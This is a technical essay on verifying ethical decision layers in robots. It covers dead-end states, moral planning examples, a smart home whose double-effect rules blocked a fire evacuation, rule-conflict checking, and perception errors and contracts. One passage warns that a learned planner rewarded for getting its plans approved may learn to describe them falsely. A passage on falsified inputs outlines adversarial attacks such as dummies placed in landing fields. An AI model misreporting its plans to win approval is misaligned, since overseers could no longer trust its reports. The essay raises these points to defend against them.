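The number of states grows quickly with each person or object added to the model. A robot and two humans can occupy a five-by-five grid in 25³ = 15,625 ways, and a robot and five humans in about 244 million. Heck and colleagues' largest model had about 87,000 states. If the machine cannot observe the true state, the engineer has to track every combination of possible states, and the number of combinations grows much faster. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a problem of this kind into linked parts and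 computes their shields in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to scale more efficiently.

The surviving set can also be empty. Suppose cleaners close the wide corridor to robots entering from the hall. Round 1 deletes the narrow corridor as before. The hall then has no safe exit, so round 2 deletes it, and round 3 deletes the wide corridor because it leads only to the hall. No layer could then guarantee compliance from any starting point, so the hospital would have to change the building, the robot or the rules.

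The grid study probably has a similar problem. Both humans may walk towards the hole at the same time, and Dennis and colleagues accept that the robot would then have to leave one of them at risk. A better first move would have improved human 2's chances, but probably no first move could have guaranteed that both humans stayed safe. An engineer who ran the deletion would learn this before deployment.

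### Judging whole courses of action

When no course of action is sure to comply, a machine can still compare the risks of different courses. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) notes that most existing systems choose whichever action looks best immediately. The system it presents compares complete policies, each of which specifies what to do in every state at every time step.

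The example is an old dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simpler version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing at once has an expected value of −5. Waiting for one hour scores −6, but waiting for both scores −8.4, because his probability of surviving both hours is only 0.16. If stealing scored −7 instead, looking only one hour ahead would favour waiting, even though waiting until the delivery is worse than stealing.

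Expected value is only one of the moral theories the method can use. It also applies a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. For every outcome of every policy, the program constructs an argument that the policy was right. An outcome of a rival policy defeats this argument, according to a given moral theory, if two conditions hold:

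- The rival outcome was better.
- The rival policy could already have been expected to do better when the decision was made.

The second condition prevents a choice from being judged by luck. Under a theory that counts only expected deaths, Hal's death is grounds for objection if he waited, but not if he stole the insulin, because stealing minimised expected deaths. A policy's non-acceptability score is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by the number of objections to it. The program chooses a policy with the lowest score, and a score of zero means that no outcome would give grounds for regret.

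Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version with a decision every ten minutes for 200 minutes, in which Hal might get caught on the way and could leave money for Carla. When Hal's and Carla's welfare had equal priority, the program chose theft with a score of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raised the score to 0.237 but did not change the choice. When Carla's welfare came first, Hal had to stay at home. Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time.

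The deletion method finds the states from which the machine can certainly comply, but gives no guidance when there are no such states. Kolker and colleagues' program always returns a policy if one fits the budget, but that policy may lead into a dead end if the risk seems worth taking. The program also needs a probability for every outcome and a definition of what each moral theory values.

The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Twenty steps with two outcomes each give about a million histories for a single policy, and the program compares histories across policies. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current version for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. For larger problems, they suggest looking only a fixed number of steps ahead or sampling some of the histories. Either change would make the program faster, but it could then miss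 a dead end beyond the last step it examines or in a history it did not sample.

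## When the rules leave nothing permitted

A planner may offer a good action that doesn't lead to a dead end, and the rules may still forbid it. If they also forbid every other action, no compliant option is left and the availability claim fails. A better planner cannot fix this, because the fault lies in the rules or their encoding.

### The smart home that did not evacuate

The smart home in Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. When a fire breaks out at night, it should turn on the lights so that people can see, and tell them to leave. Its developers expected the ethical program to approve this, but the program rejected it.

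The program applied the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic theology that allows harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a goal or a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, proposed using the principle as a checking layer over an existing system of any design, provided that the system exposes a few parameters. Dennis and Fisher's program, Juno, is a new version of HERA built so that a model checker can examine it.

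Juno's model of the house contains five causal rules. The sign := means "is true exactly when", and ∨ means "or".

- lights on := house turns on lights
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := house attempts evacuation ∧ people can see
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger
- danger := fire

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. Everything else counts as 0 here, because the paper lists no other values. Each action in the model also has an intended result. For turning on the lights, it is that the lights are on, and for attempting an evacuation, it is that people leave.

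An option is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

- Act: the action itself has a utility of at least 0.
- No intended harm: no intended consequence has a negative utility.
- Intended good: at least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
- No harmful means: no bad consequence causes a good one.
- Balance: the utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

In this model, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The two actions give four combinations, and all four fail.

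| Combination | Total utility | Act | No intended harm | Intended good | No harmful means | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on and evacuate | 9 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Evacuate only | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Lights on only | −1 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Neither | 0 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the condition against harmful means. Without the lights, people could not see, leave or reach safety, so having the lights on (utility −1) is a means to safety (utility 10). The printed values cause two more failures. First, the lights being on is an intended consequence with negative utility. Second, no intended consequence has positive utility, because the model lists leaving the house, but not being safe, as intended. The second failure would also block an evacuation in daylight. Dennis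 and Fisher call the printed model a simplified version, so the program may not have had this fault.

"Lights on only" fails the condition on harmful means because the paper's formula requires everything that a bad consequence causes to be bad too. Here, a bad consequence causes being able to see, which has a utility of 0 and so isn't bad. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses a formula that rules out only a bad consequence that causes a good one. "Lights on only" would pass that formula but still fail three other conditions.

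### What the program does when nothing is permissible

An agent with no permissible action does nothing in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, the paper by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues that introduced Juno. The paper states a guarantee that the program has judged every action it performs to be permissible, except doing nothing. The guarantee would therefore hold even if an agent running a house did nothing during a fire.

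The related papers treat inaction in three ways. Doing nothing fails the 2024 conditions. Lindner and colleagues say the principle of double effect does not apply to inaction, because they model it as having no direct consequences. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018), inaction is the correct choice. In that paper's example, a house could keep a child quiet with a video game, which the model counts as bad for the child. The principle rejects the game as a harmful means, whether or not the house also reminds the mother to wrap presents, so only doing nothing is permitted. Anyone judging a proof about such a layer needs to know which treatment it uses.

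### The repair and what sign-off misses

Juno's developers could not agree on how to resolve the fire example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards moving the negative utility from the lights being on to the electricity use this causes. The lights being on would have a utility of 0, and electricity use would be a separate consequence with a utility of −1. Electricity use does not help anyone to escape, so it is a side effect and not a means.

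This removes two of the three failures for "lights on and evacuate". The option still has no intended good until somebody lists people's safety as an intended result of the evacuation. With that change it passes all five conditions, and the other three combinations still fail on balance. The repair also depends on the remaining values. In Dennis's 2023 slides, leaving the house has a utility of −1, which would make leaving a harmful means to safety wherever the negative utility of the lights was assigned.

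Deleting the condition on harmful means would be simpler, but the condition is useful in other cases. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that tells an elderly man it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise and so makes him healthy (5). The condition forbids the lie for the same reason that it forbids the lights. But if a designer made the same repair here, moving the −1 from the false belief to a later loss of trust, the robot would be allowed to lie.

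Stakeholders can approve a machine's explicit values and rules without noticing what they imply. In the fire example, even the developers had missed an implication of their own model. This counts against some designers' argument that such approval makes the machine correct by construction. A resident who agrees that lighting has a small negative value is also unlikely to care whether the −1 is assigned to the lights or to the electricity, though the verdict depends on it. Residents can more usefully approve an outcome, such as "if there is a fire, the house evacuates, by day or night", which a model checker can then test. The 2021 paper proved that Juno always attempts to evacuate in a fire when it uses a utilitarian or a Kantian theory, but it reports no such proof for double effect.

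### A mistake, a conflict or a dilemma

An empty set of compliant options can have three causes, and they call for different remedies.

The smart home's rules contain a mistake. Nobody thinks that evacuating with the lights on is wrong, so the designers should correct the model.

Rules can conflict even when each is sensible, if nobody has decided which should give way. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a home-care robot that must call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm, while another rule forbids the call if a person is lying on the floor and has not agreed to it. People can settle this in advance, and most would presumably give the fire priority.

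In a true dilemma, the rules match what people intended, but every option still involves a serious wrong. The trolley problem is the standard example. When Lindner and colleagues ran it through HERA, HERA's utilitarian theory required diverting the trolley. Another of its theories rejects an option only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none, and it permitted either choice.

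A program cannot tell these causes apart, because in each case it finds only that no option passes. People have to look at the case and decide whether they agree on what the machine should do. By this test, some textbook dilemmas are only conflicts. For example, *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) presents "Plato's dilemma", in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a sick child to hospital. Almost everyone would agree that the parent should go to the hospital.

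### Four ways to respond

Mistakes need correcting, but designers can prepare for conflicts and dilemmas in four ways. Each changes the meaning of "compliant".

| Response | Meaning of "compliant" | What a proof can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the violations | No other option on offer is less bad | The layer always picks a least bad option |
| Write exceptions into the rules | The option obeys the rules as amended | The layer breaks no amended rule, if those rules never conflict |
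| Add duties that follow a breach | The machine makes the required amends, but the first duty stays broken | Every breach leads to the stated remedy in time |
| Hand over to a person | The layer alerts somebody in the stated situations | The alert always goes out, but not that the result is good |

Ranking always produces an answer, as with the aircraft's ethical policy, but it does not correct a mistake. Suppose the smart home counted each failed condition equally. Evacuating with the lights on fails three conditions, while doing nothing and ordering people out in the dark each fail only two, so the house would choose one of those two useless options. If the balance condition ranked above the rest, the house would evacuate people with the lights on, because only that option passes it.

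Hatschka and colleagues rank duties by level, much as Drechsler and Plump do, but they also give each duty a weight. Weights add up within a level, so three broken duties of weight 1 are as bad as one of weight 3. They tested the method as a filter on a program that plays Pac-Man under a rule against eating ghosts. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts. Sometimes two ghosts had cornered Pac-Man, leaving no compliant move. At other times Pac-Man and a ghost met at a pellet that makes ghosts edible, and Pac-Man ate the pellet and then the ghost. The published total includes both cases, so it is only an upper limit on how often the filter had no compliant move to choose.

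Exceptions suit conflicts that people have already settled. Rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, known as SLEEC rules, use a language close to English that lawyers, doctors and ethicists can write:

**when** DressingRequest **then** DressingStarted **within** 10 minutes **unless** curtainsOpen

Capitalized names refer to events, and the others refer to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time. A robot that helps people dress must start within ten minutes of a request, but the duty lapses if the curtains are open. An "unless" clause can also name a replacement duty. When several such clauses are true, the last one takes priority in the version that De Sanctis and colleagues enforce at run time, so reordering the clauses can change what the robot does. An exception cancels the original duty, so the robot has nothing to put right.

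Sometimes the original duty should still apply after it has been broken. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that arises when another has been broken. In a well-known example, a cottage must have no fence, but any fence it does have must be white. Hatschka and colleagues point out that this differs from permitting white fences. Painting the fence is "the least thing to do to set things right", but the fence still should not be there. By contrast, if the cottage is by the sea, an exception permits a fence of any colour.

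Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal logic of obligation, cannot express the fence rules. There, whatever follows from an obligatory thing is also obligatory. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. Two contradictory duties in turn imply that everything is obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues avoid this by treating duties as constraints that a solution may break for a penalty.

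SLEEC rules can state a follow-up duty with the word "otherwise". For example, a rule might require a robot to call a nurse within 5 minutes of a fall, otherwise to call an ambulance within 2 minutes. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) formally defines such a rule as fulfilled if the robot misses the first deadline but meets the second. A robot that never calls the nurse could therefore still be proven to fulfil all its rules. If the missed call matters in itself, the verifier needs a separate property for it.

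Handing control to a person avoids having to program an answer to a dilemma. The German ethics code for automated vehicles states that designers cannot program decisions in genuine dilemmas so that "they are ethically unquestionable". Alves, Dennis and Fisher cite the code in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions on a Road Traffic Scenario*, which describes a design for a car with a separate ethical agent. In their example, the light is green, a pedestrian is hurrying across and another car is close behind. One plan protects the pedestrian and the other protects the passengers. Both have a utility of 10, so the ethical agent tells the driver to take control. If there is no car behind, protecting the pedestrian has a higher utility (10) than obeying the traffic rules (9), so the agent recommends braking.

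A tie does not reliably indicate a dilemma, because two harmless plans can tie and one terrible plan can score slightly better than another. There is also little time to hand over control, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres if the driver takes three seconds to respond. In the design by Alves and colleagues, which they had not yet built or verified, the driving agent may reject the ethical agent's advice, so a proof about the advice would not establish what the car does. A handover is easier to defend where waiting is safe. For instance, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask people what they think when its ethical theories disagree.

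### Checking rules for conflicts before deployment

Designers can look for conflicts before any robot runs. Feng and colleagues' tool translates SLEEC rules into logical formulas and asks a solver whether any history of events could satisfy them all. It looks for five kinds of fault:

- Vacuous conflict: a rule can never apply without some rule being broken. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request.
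- Situational conflict: a rule leads to an unavoidable breach only in certain circumstances.
- Redundancy: other rules already imply this one.
- Restrictiveness: the rules prevent something people want. If a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, it cannot stay with the patient for 30 minutes.
- Insufficiency: the rules allow something that people have listed as a concern.

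Situational conflicts are the hardest to spot by reading the rules. In an artificial example, a robot that has called for support must open the curtains within 40 minutes, but a certain request obliges it to keep them closed for 30 minutes. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the robot can still open them between minutes 35 and 40. If it comes at minute 10 or later and the curtains are still closed, the robot cannot meet both obligations. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes such conflicts as dead ends. The rules alone create them, whereas the hospital robot's conflict also depended on the narrow corridor.

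To find a conflict, the solver would have to show that some history has no compliant continuation. Feng and colleagues use a simpler test, checking whether any required event is prohibited throughout its time window. Every conflict this test reports is real, but it misses conflicts in which no required response is directly blocked, so finding none does not prove that the rules are free of conflict.

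Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, such as care robots and drones that detect tree disease. They were co-authors of the paper but had not developed the tool. Feng and colleagues report 62 issues in these rules. Kolyakov and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same exercise, report 40 and do not explain the difference. That is roughly one issue for every four to six rules, although the issues include redundancies as well as conflicts.

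People then have to decide how to change the rules. Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool's explanations, partly by hiding irrelevant measures, and tested them with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved issues faster than with the old version, although the new version also autocompleted their typing. The researchers recorded how long people took and which information they used, but not whether the amended rules were ethically better.

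The solver also assumes that any event can happen when a rule requires it. A robot with no telephone signal could break a rule even if the rules are consistent, so this check covers only part of the availability claim. A restrictiveness check would find a fault like the smart home's only if somebody had written down that the house should evacuate at night.

### Whether "least bad" should count as verified

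Critics can object that proving a machine selects the least bad action lets it count as verified while it does harm. A robot could let somebody fall into a hole every day and still satisfy the theorem Dennis and colleagues proved about their consequence engine, as long as the engine predicted the same result for every other action.

The reply is that no layer could do better with the same options. Somebody also has to specify what the machine does in these cases, because without instructions it still does something, even if it only stands idle in a burning house. Besides the "least worst" property, Dennis's slides include scenario checks and checks that the machine respects overriding safety concerns and legal limits.

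This reply supports the proof, but not a broader claim that the machine behaves ethically. The proof does not show whether a better planner, an earlier decision or a corrected rule would have left a compliant option. A verifier should therefore ask for separate results for the two halves of the selection claim, and for a measurement of how often the layer has no compliant option. A layer that decides twice a second and has no compliant option in only 1 decision out of 10,000 will still break a rule about every 83 minutes.

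## Checking the information the layer relies on

An ethical layer can choose correctly from a good set of options and still break a rule because an annotation it relies on is false. Most demonstrations of ethical layers assume this information is accurate instead of testing it.

### How demonstrations supply the facts

Arkin's group called it "a major assumption of this research" that a machine can tell targets apart accurately despite the confusion of war, as quoted in Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey. The governor relies on the machine's perception system to give each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. People set the certainty required for each class before the mission. In the simulations, the scenario supplied the facts. If it had left out the cemetery, the governor would not have applied the prohibition on attacking cultural property,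 even though its reasoning would have been just as correct.

"Accurately" also needs a definition. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in an area are combatants, and the perception system correctly classifies 99 per cent of combatants and 99 per cent of noncombatants. It then labels 99 combatants and 99 noncombatants as combatants, so half of the people it marks as possible targets are noncombatants.

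Dennis and Fisher found that the other case studies they surveyed either used very simple methods to turn data into evidence or used an oracle, a stand-in that supplies facts in the form the layer needs. GenEth began with scenarios written by hand, and Ethan's plans were already annotated. Even the trials with Nao robots used a kind of oracle. Bremner and colleagues tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects with four cameras, 30 times a second, so the robot never had to find the human with its own sensors. These shortcuts let researchers study the decision in isolation, but they don't show how often a robot in a home or on a street would have the right facts.

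### Sensing, translation and prediction

An annotation can be false because of an error in sensing, in translating sensor data into the layer's concepts, or in predicting what an option will do. For example, if an aircraft is looking for a field to land in, the annotation for one field may be "no people at risk".

| Source of error | Why the annotation is false | How engineers can measure such errors |
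|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera misses a person lying in long grass | Compare detections with people's known positions |
| Translation | The camera detects a tent, but the program does not treat tents as a sign of people | Compare the program's labels with human judgements |
| Prediction | The field is empty now, but a runner enters it before the aircraft lands | Compare forecasts with what happens |

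Engineers can compare a forecast with the outcome only for the option the machine takes. If the aircraft lands in one field, nobody learns what would have happened in the others. The layer's choice also depended on the forecasts for those other fields, but they mostly go unchecked.

In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) argued that autonomous weapons will struggle to recognise surrender, partly because robots have difficulty building an accurate picture of the world from their sensors and partly because the signals of surrender depend on context. A better camera might detect raised hands more reliably, but it would not show whether the person is surrendering or waving to a friend.

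Translation is especially difficult when the layer's concepts are abstract. GenEth's care robot uses "readiness", which depends mainly on battery charge, and "good", which no instrument measures. Dennis and Fisher say researchers lack an understanding of which concepts make suitable inputs and of how far annotations should report severity and uncertainty. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, concludes that existing languages cannot adequately specify what a perception component should do. One of its examples of a hard-to-define property is letting people pass "when culturally appropriate". Engineers cannot count how often a machine misapplies such a phrase until people agree on what it covers.

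Sensors cannot supply some facts. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home robot whose owner smokes. They suggest that the robot should confirm that the owner knows the risks and then stop interfering. The robot has to ask the owner to confirm this, so asking must be one of its options.

### What one simulator assumes

The simulator in Bremner and colleagues' ethical layer relies on the following assumptions.

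| Subject | Assumption | Possible result if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Walks in a straight line | The robot waits at a point that the person never reaches |
| Human | Is heading for an object, which the simulator takes to be the one nearest their line of travel | The simulator predicts a safe destination for somebody who is walking into danger |
| Human | Does not know which objects are dangerous | The robot obstructs somebody who has knowingly accepted the risk, such as a repair engineer |
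| Human | Avoids known obstacles and stops within half a metre of the robot | The person walks around the robot and into danger |
| Robot | Takes the shortest path to its goal | The robot arrives too late to intercept the person |
| Robot | Avoids known obstacles and stops within half a metre of the human or a dangerous object | The robot hits the person or damages itself |
| Robot | Has an object as its goal | The simulator evaluates the wrong journey |
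| World | Contains only stationary objects, each labelled safe or dangerous | The simulator ignores a moving trolley or a hazard with the wrong label |

The planner's interception points are not objects, so the assumption about the robot's goal presumably covers only the tasks that the controller proposes.

Every rescue depends on the assumption that people stop near the robot. If a person would not stop, the simulator will still predict that intercepting them would keep them safe, and the layer will choose to intercept, which is correct given that prediction. The proof about the decision module does not cover errors in the prediction.

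In the trials, a robot stood in for the human. It walked to an object with no information about danger and stopped when the ethical robot came close. This is how the simulator assumed a human would behave, so the trials cannot show how often real people would behave that way.

A safety margin helped the rescue succeed even though the simulator misjudged walking times. Danger began 1 metre from the hazardous object, but the layer treated any distance below 1.5 metres as too close. The slow stand-in human took 25 seconds to cross the half-metre between those two distances, so the layer had time to revise its plan about 25 times. A real adult would cross it in less than half a second.

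Bremner and colleagues also report that a probabilistic model of the earlier consequence engine in a grid world gave very different results from the experiments with real robots.

### How often a correct layer would break the rule

Suppose engineers have proved an aircraft's ethical layer correct. In 1 decision in 50, a person is in the field the layer would otherwise prefer. If the detector finds the person, the layer chooses another field. The detector misses such a person 1 time in 1,000, and the layer then sends the aircraft to the field with the person in it.

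- Chance of a violation at each decision: 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,000
- Expected violations in 10,000 decisions: 10,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.2
- Chance of at least one violation in 10,000 decisions: 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.18

The proof of the selection claim still holds, but the aircraft has about an 18 per cent chance of landing on somebody's field at least once. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, engineers would have to cut the miss rate to about 1 in 20,000.

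They would also need evidence for that rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses no more than 1 person in 1,000, they would have to test it on about 3,000 independent examples and find no misses. For 1 in 20,000, they would need about 60,000. The examples must also resemble what the aircraft will meet in use.

Leahy and colleagues discuss a similar problem for whole machines. To show statistically that a vehicle has fewer than one accident per million hours, people would have to operate unverified vehicles for a long time. Engineers of conventional systems instead work out how reliable each sensor, motor and controller must be for the whole system to meet its target. A limit on the detector's miss rate could be one of those requirements.

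### The cost of caution

Engineers can make a detector miss fewer people by having it report a person on weaker evidence, but it will then report more people who are not there. Suppose four empty fields are available, and the detector wrongly reports a person in each one 10 per cent of the time, independently. It will flag all four once in 10,000 decisions on average (0.1⁴), leaving the layer with no option that looks compliant, even though all four are. With only two fields, this would happen once in 100 decisions.

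If the layer can only veto, the aircraft then has nowhere to land. A layer that ranks options will still choose a field, and if these four are the only options, nobody is hurt. But suppose a fifth field has a person in it. All five now carry the same warning about people, so the layer must decide by a lesser concern, such as damage to the aircraft. It may then choose the occupied field, a violation caused by the false alarms on the other four.

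More informative annotations would reduce this problem. If the detector reported a 5 per cent chance of a person in each empty field and a 99 per cent chance in the occupied one, the layer could still distinguish the fields. The ethical policy would then need a rule for comparing a small chance of serious harm with a certain but minor harm, which a plain ranking of violations does not provide.

### Errors that occur together

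These calculations treat errors as independent, but one cause can produce several errors at once. In the example with four empty fields, suppose that 1 decision in 100 is made in fog, when the detector wrongly flags each field 90 per cent of the time, and that its average rate of false alarms is still 10 per cent. It then flags all four fields about 66 times in 10,000 decisions instead of once.

The calculation of violations has a similar weakness. A person is in the preferred field in 200 of 10,000 decisions. Suppose engineers measured the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in daylight, but half of those 200 decisions take place at dusk, when the detector misses 1 person in 20. The expected number of violations is then 100 × 1/1,000 + 100 × 1/20 = 5.1, not 0.2.

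Adding a second sensor may help less than expected, because both sensors can fail from the same cause. If two cameras each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person 1 time in a million. But if glare blinds both cameras 1 time in 10,000, they both miss the person at least that often, which is 100 times the calculated rate. Multiplying the failure rates of several protective layers can underestimate the risk for the same reason.

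### Falsified inputs

A detector's miss rate in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how well it resists deliberate deception. If an attacker finds a pattern of clothing that always defeats the detector, it will miss everyone who wears that pattern, however rarely it misses other people. An attacker can also cause false alarms. For example, placing a dummy in every field could leave the layer with no option that looks compliant and force it to use its fallback action.

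Attackers can alter the scene, the sensor's signal, a stored map or the message that carries an annotation. Authenticating messages protects against a forged annotation but not against an altered scene, such as one with a dummy placed in a field. The proof of selection protects against neither, because it assumes the annotations are correct.

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes two general defences against bad inputs. Researchers add designed disturbances to a vision system's inputs to find the ones most likely to make it fail. They also build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which the system is more likely to get wrong. But testers find only the weaknesses that their disturbances expose, and an attacker may be able to design an input that looks familiar to the detector. To defend against an attacker, engineers need an error limit that holds for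 every disturbance within a stated range, not just on average.

A planner that describes its own plans can also produce false annotations. If training rewards a learned planner for getting its plans accepted, it may learn to produce favourable descriptions whether or not they are true. A separate component should therefore write the annotations, or at least check them.

### Contracts on perception

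No vision system matches the world perfectly, but engineers can set limits on its errors and then prove that the machine tolerates any error within those limits. Such a limit is called a perception contract. Let *P*(*s*) be the set of estimates that the contract allows when the true state is *s*. The contract has two conditions, and for an ethical layer they would be:

- Conformance: in every state *s*, and under every listed condition such as rain or fog, the actual estimate *e* is in *P*(*s*).
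- Correctness: for every *e* in *P*(*s*), the layer's choice is compliant in the true state, so *L*(*e*, *O*) ∈ *C*(*s*).

For example, a hospital robot must pass people at a distance of at least 1 metre, and its contract guarantees that its measurements are never wrong by more than 20 centimetres. The ethical layer therefore lets the robot pass only if it measures at least 1.2 metres of clearance. Proving that the real clearance is then at least 1 metre takes only arithmetic. However, the robot may refuse to pass even when the real clearance is almost 1.4 metres.

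Contracts replace the information claim with a weaker requirement that allows errors unless they lead to a non-compliant choice. However, someone still has to show that the perception system conforms to its contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) points out that perception contracts assume a limit on the vision system's error. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026), earlier researchers used contracts to verify lane keeping and drone landing, but could check conformance only against data because vision systems depend on their surroundings in complex ways.

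Miao and colleagues also developed a way to use a contract while the machine is running. The machine does not know the true state then, so they reverse the contract and ask which states could have produced the current estimate:

*P*⁻¹(*e*) = {*s* : *e* ∈ *P*(*s*)}

The controller acts as if the riskiest of the states that could be true were the actual one. If the car ahead could be between 15 and 25 metres away, for instance, the controller assumes it is 15 metres away.

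Miao and colleagues tested the method in simulation, in various weather conditions, on cars that used neural networks to detect lanes and the vehicle ahead. They chose 45 scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, or 73 per cent, and journeys in those scenarios took 2.8 per cent longer on average. The 73 per cent is the share of these failures that the correction prevented, so it doesn't measure how often the corrected car would drive safely overall.

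The paper attributes the 12 remaining failures to violations of conformance, meaning that the predicted set of possible states did not always contain the true one. A Bayesian neural network, which outputs its uncertainty along with its estimate, predicted this set. The correction therefore depended on a second learned component, which could also be wrong.

Choosing the riskiest state is simple when a shorter distance is always more dangerous, but the riskiest state can differ from one ethical rule to another, leaving no single worst case to assume. Suppose a patient refuses medication, and a care robot can't tell whether the patient has understood the consequences. Accepting the refusal could endanger the patient's health if they haven't understood, while pressing them to take the medication could violate their autonomy if they have.

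### Sets of possible states

Alternatively, the layer can keep every possible state and allow an option only if it is compliant in all of them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that does this by finding the safe actions for each state and allowing only those that are safe in all of them.

They set the size of the set by conformal prediction, a statistical method for putting calibrated limits on a model's errors. Engineers run the vision system on calibration images whose true states they know and measure how badly it does on each. They then find the cut-off that would have included the true state in, say, 95 per cent of cases, and apply it to new images. If *S* is the resulting set and *α* is the permitted error rate, the guarantee is:

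Probability(*s* ∈ *S*) ≥ 1 − *α*

This holds however the vision system works, as long as the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulation where a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The system had to determine from camera images which of five positions and three headings the robot had. They used 5,500 images, 15 per cent of them for calibration. They then ran a model checker on a probabilistic model of the shielded robot for up to 30 steps, with guarantees of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent.

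Stronger guarantees made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. The robot completed its run more often with a 95 per cent guarantee than with a shield that relied on a single estimate, but less often with stronger guarantees, because it was then very likely to get stuck. The single-estimate shield never left the robot stuck, because it allowed at least one action in every state. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could take another reading, stop or call an operator, but they did not model these responses.

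The guarantee applies to each image separately. If errors were independent, the chance that all 30 sets contained the true state would be about 21 per cent with a 95 per cent guarantee and 86 per cent with a 99.5 per cent guarantee. A set that omits the true state does not always lead to an unsafe action, so these figures do not show how often the system would act unsafely.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. Suppose 5 per cent of images are foggy. If the set contains the true state in 99 per cent of clear images but only 20 per cent of foggy ones, the average is still just over 95 per cent. The same could happen with people in wheelchairs if they appear in few images. An ethical layer should therefore have a separate guarantee for each group its rules protect and for each condition, such as fog.

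Scarbro and colleagues did not prove a safety guarantee for the complete system, although they promised "run-time safety guarantees under perception errors" in their abstract. Their theorem about safety over many steps assumes perfect perception. Even for a single step with imperfect perception, they left the guarantee to future work, because a shielded robot visits different places from those in the calibration images. They proposed collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but had not tested whether this would work.

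Engineers can also include the remaining uncertainty in their calculations. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* models a vision-based system with a range for each probability instead of a single value. It combines verification of this model with checks in the environment where the system will operate. In the aircraft example, if engineers knew only that the miss rate lay between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 decisions would lie between about 10 and 63 per cent. Tests in the operating environment could then show whether the true rate was inside the range.

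### Monitoring the assumptions

Other assumptions may hold when a machine starts work and fail later, which Farrell and colleagues warn can invalidate earlier verification. To detect such failures, Bremner and colleagues recommend that engineers write down which sequences of events they assume can occur. Software turns this description into both the verification environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs on the deployed machine, so the proof and the monitor use the same assumptions. If the monitor observes a sequence that the description excludes, the machine is in an "unverified" state and can react.

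Farrell and colleagues describe a case study of monitors on a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris. The engineers formalised 20 requirements, including that the vision system produces valid data, that the arm touches the object in the right place and that it applies the right force. They deliberately introduced faults in simulation and on a physical test rig, and the monitors detected them. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into limitations of the real hardware. Because the engineers chose the faults, the tests do not show how many unexpected faults the monitors would catch.

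A monitor can check an assumption only if the machine can observe whether it holds. For the Nao robot, a monitor could check whether a person is walking in a straight line by comparing successive positions. It could not check directly whether the person detector had missed someone, because a missed person does not appear in the detector's output. A second type of sensor might reveal the error, and a check for unfamiliar inputs might warn that an error is likely. Some false assumptions can be detected only when it is too late for a warning to help. For example, a monitor can detect that a person will not stop for the robot only when that person walks past it.

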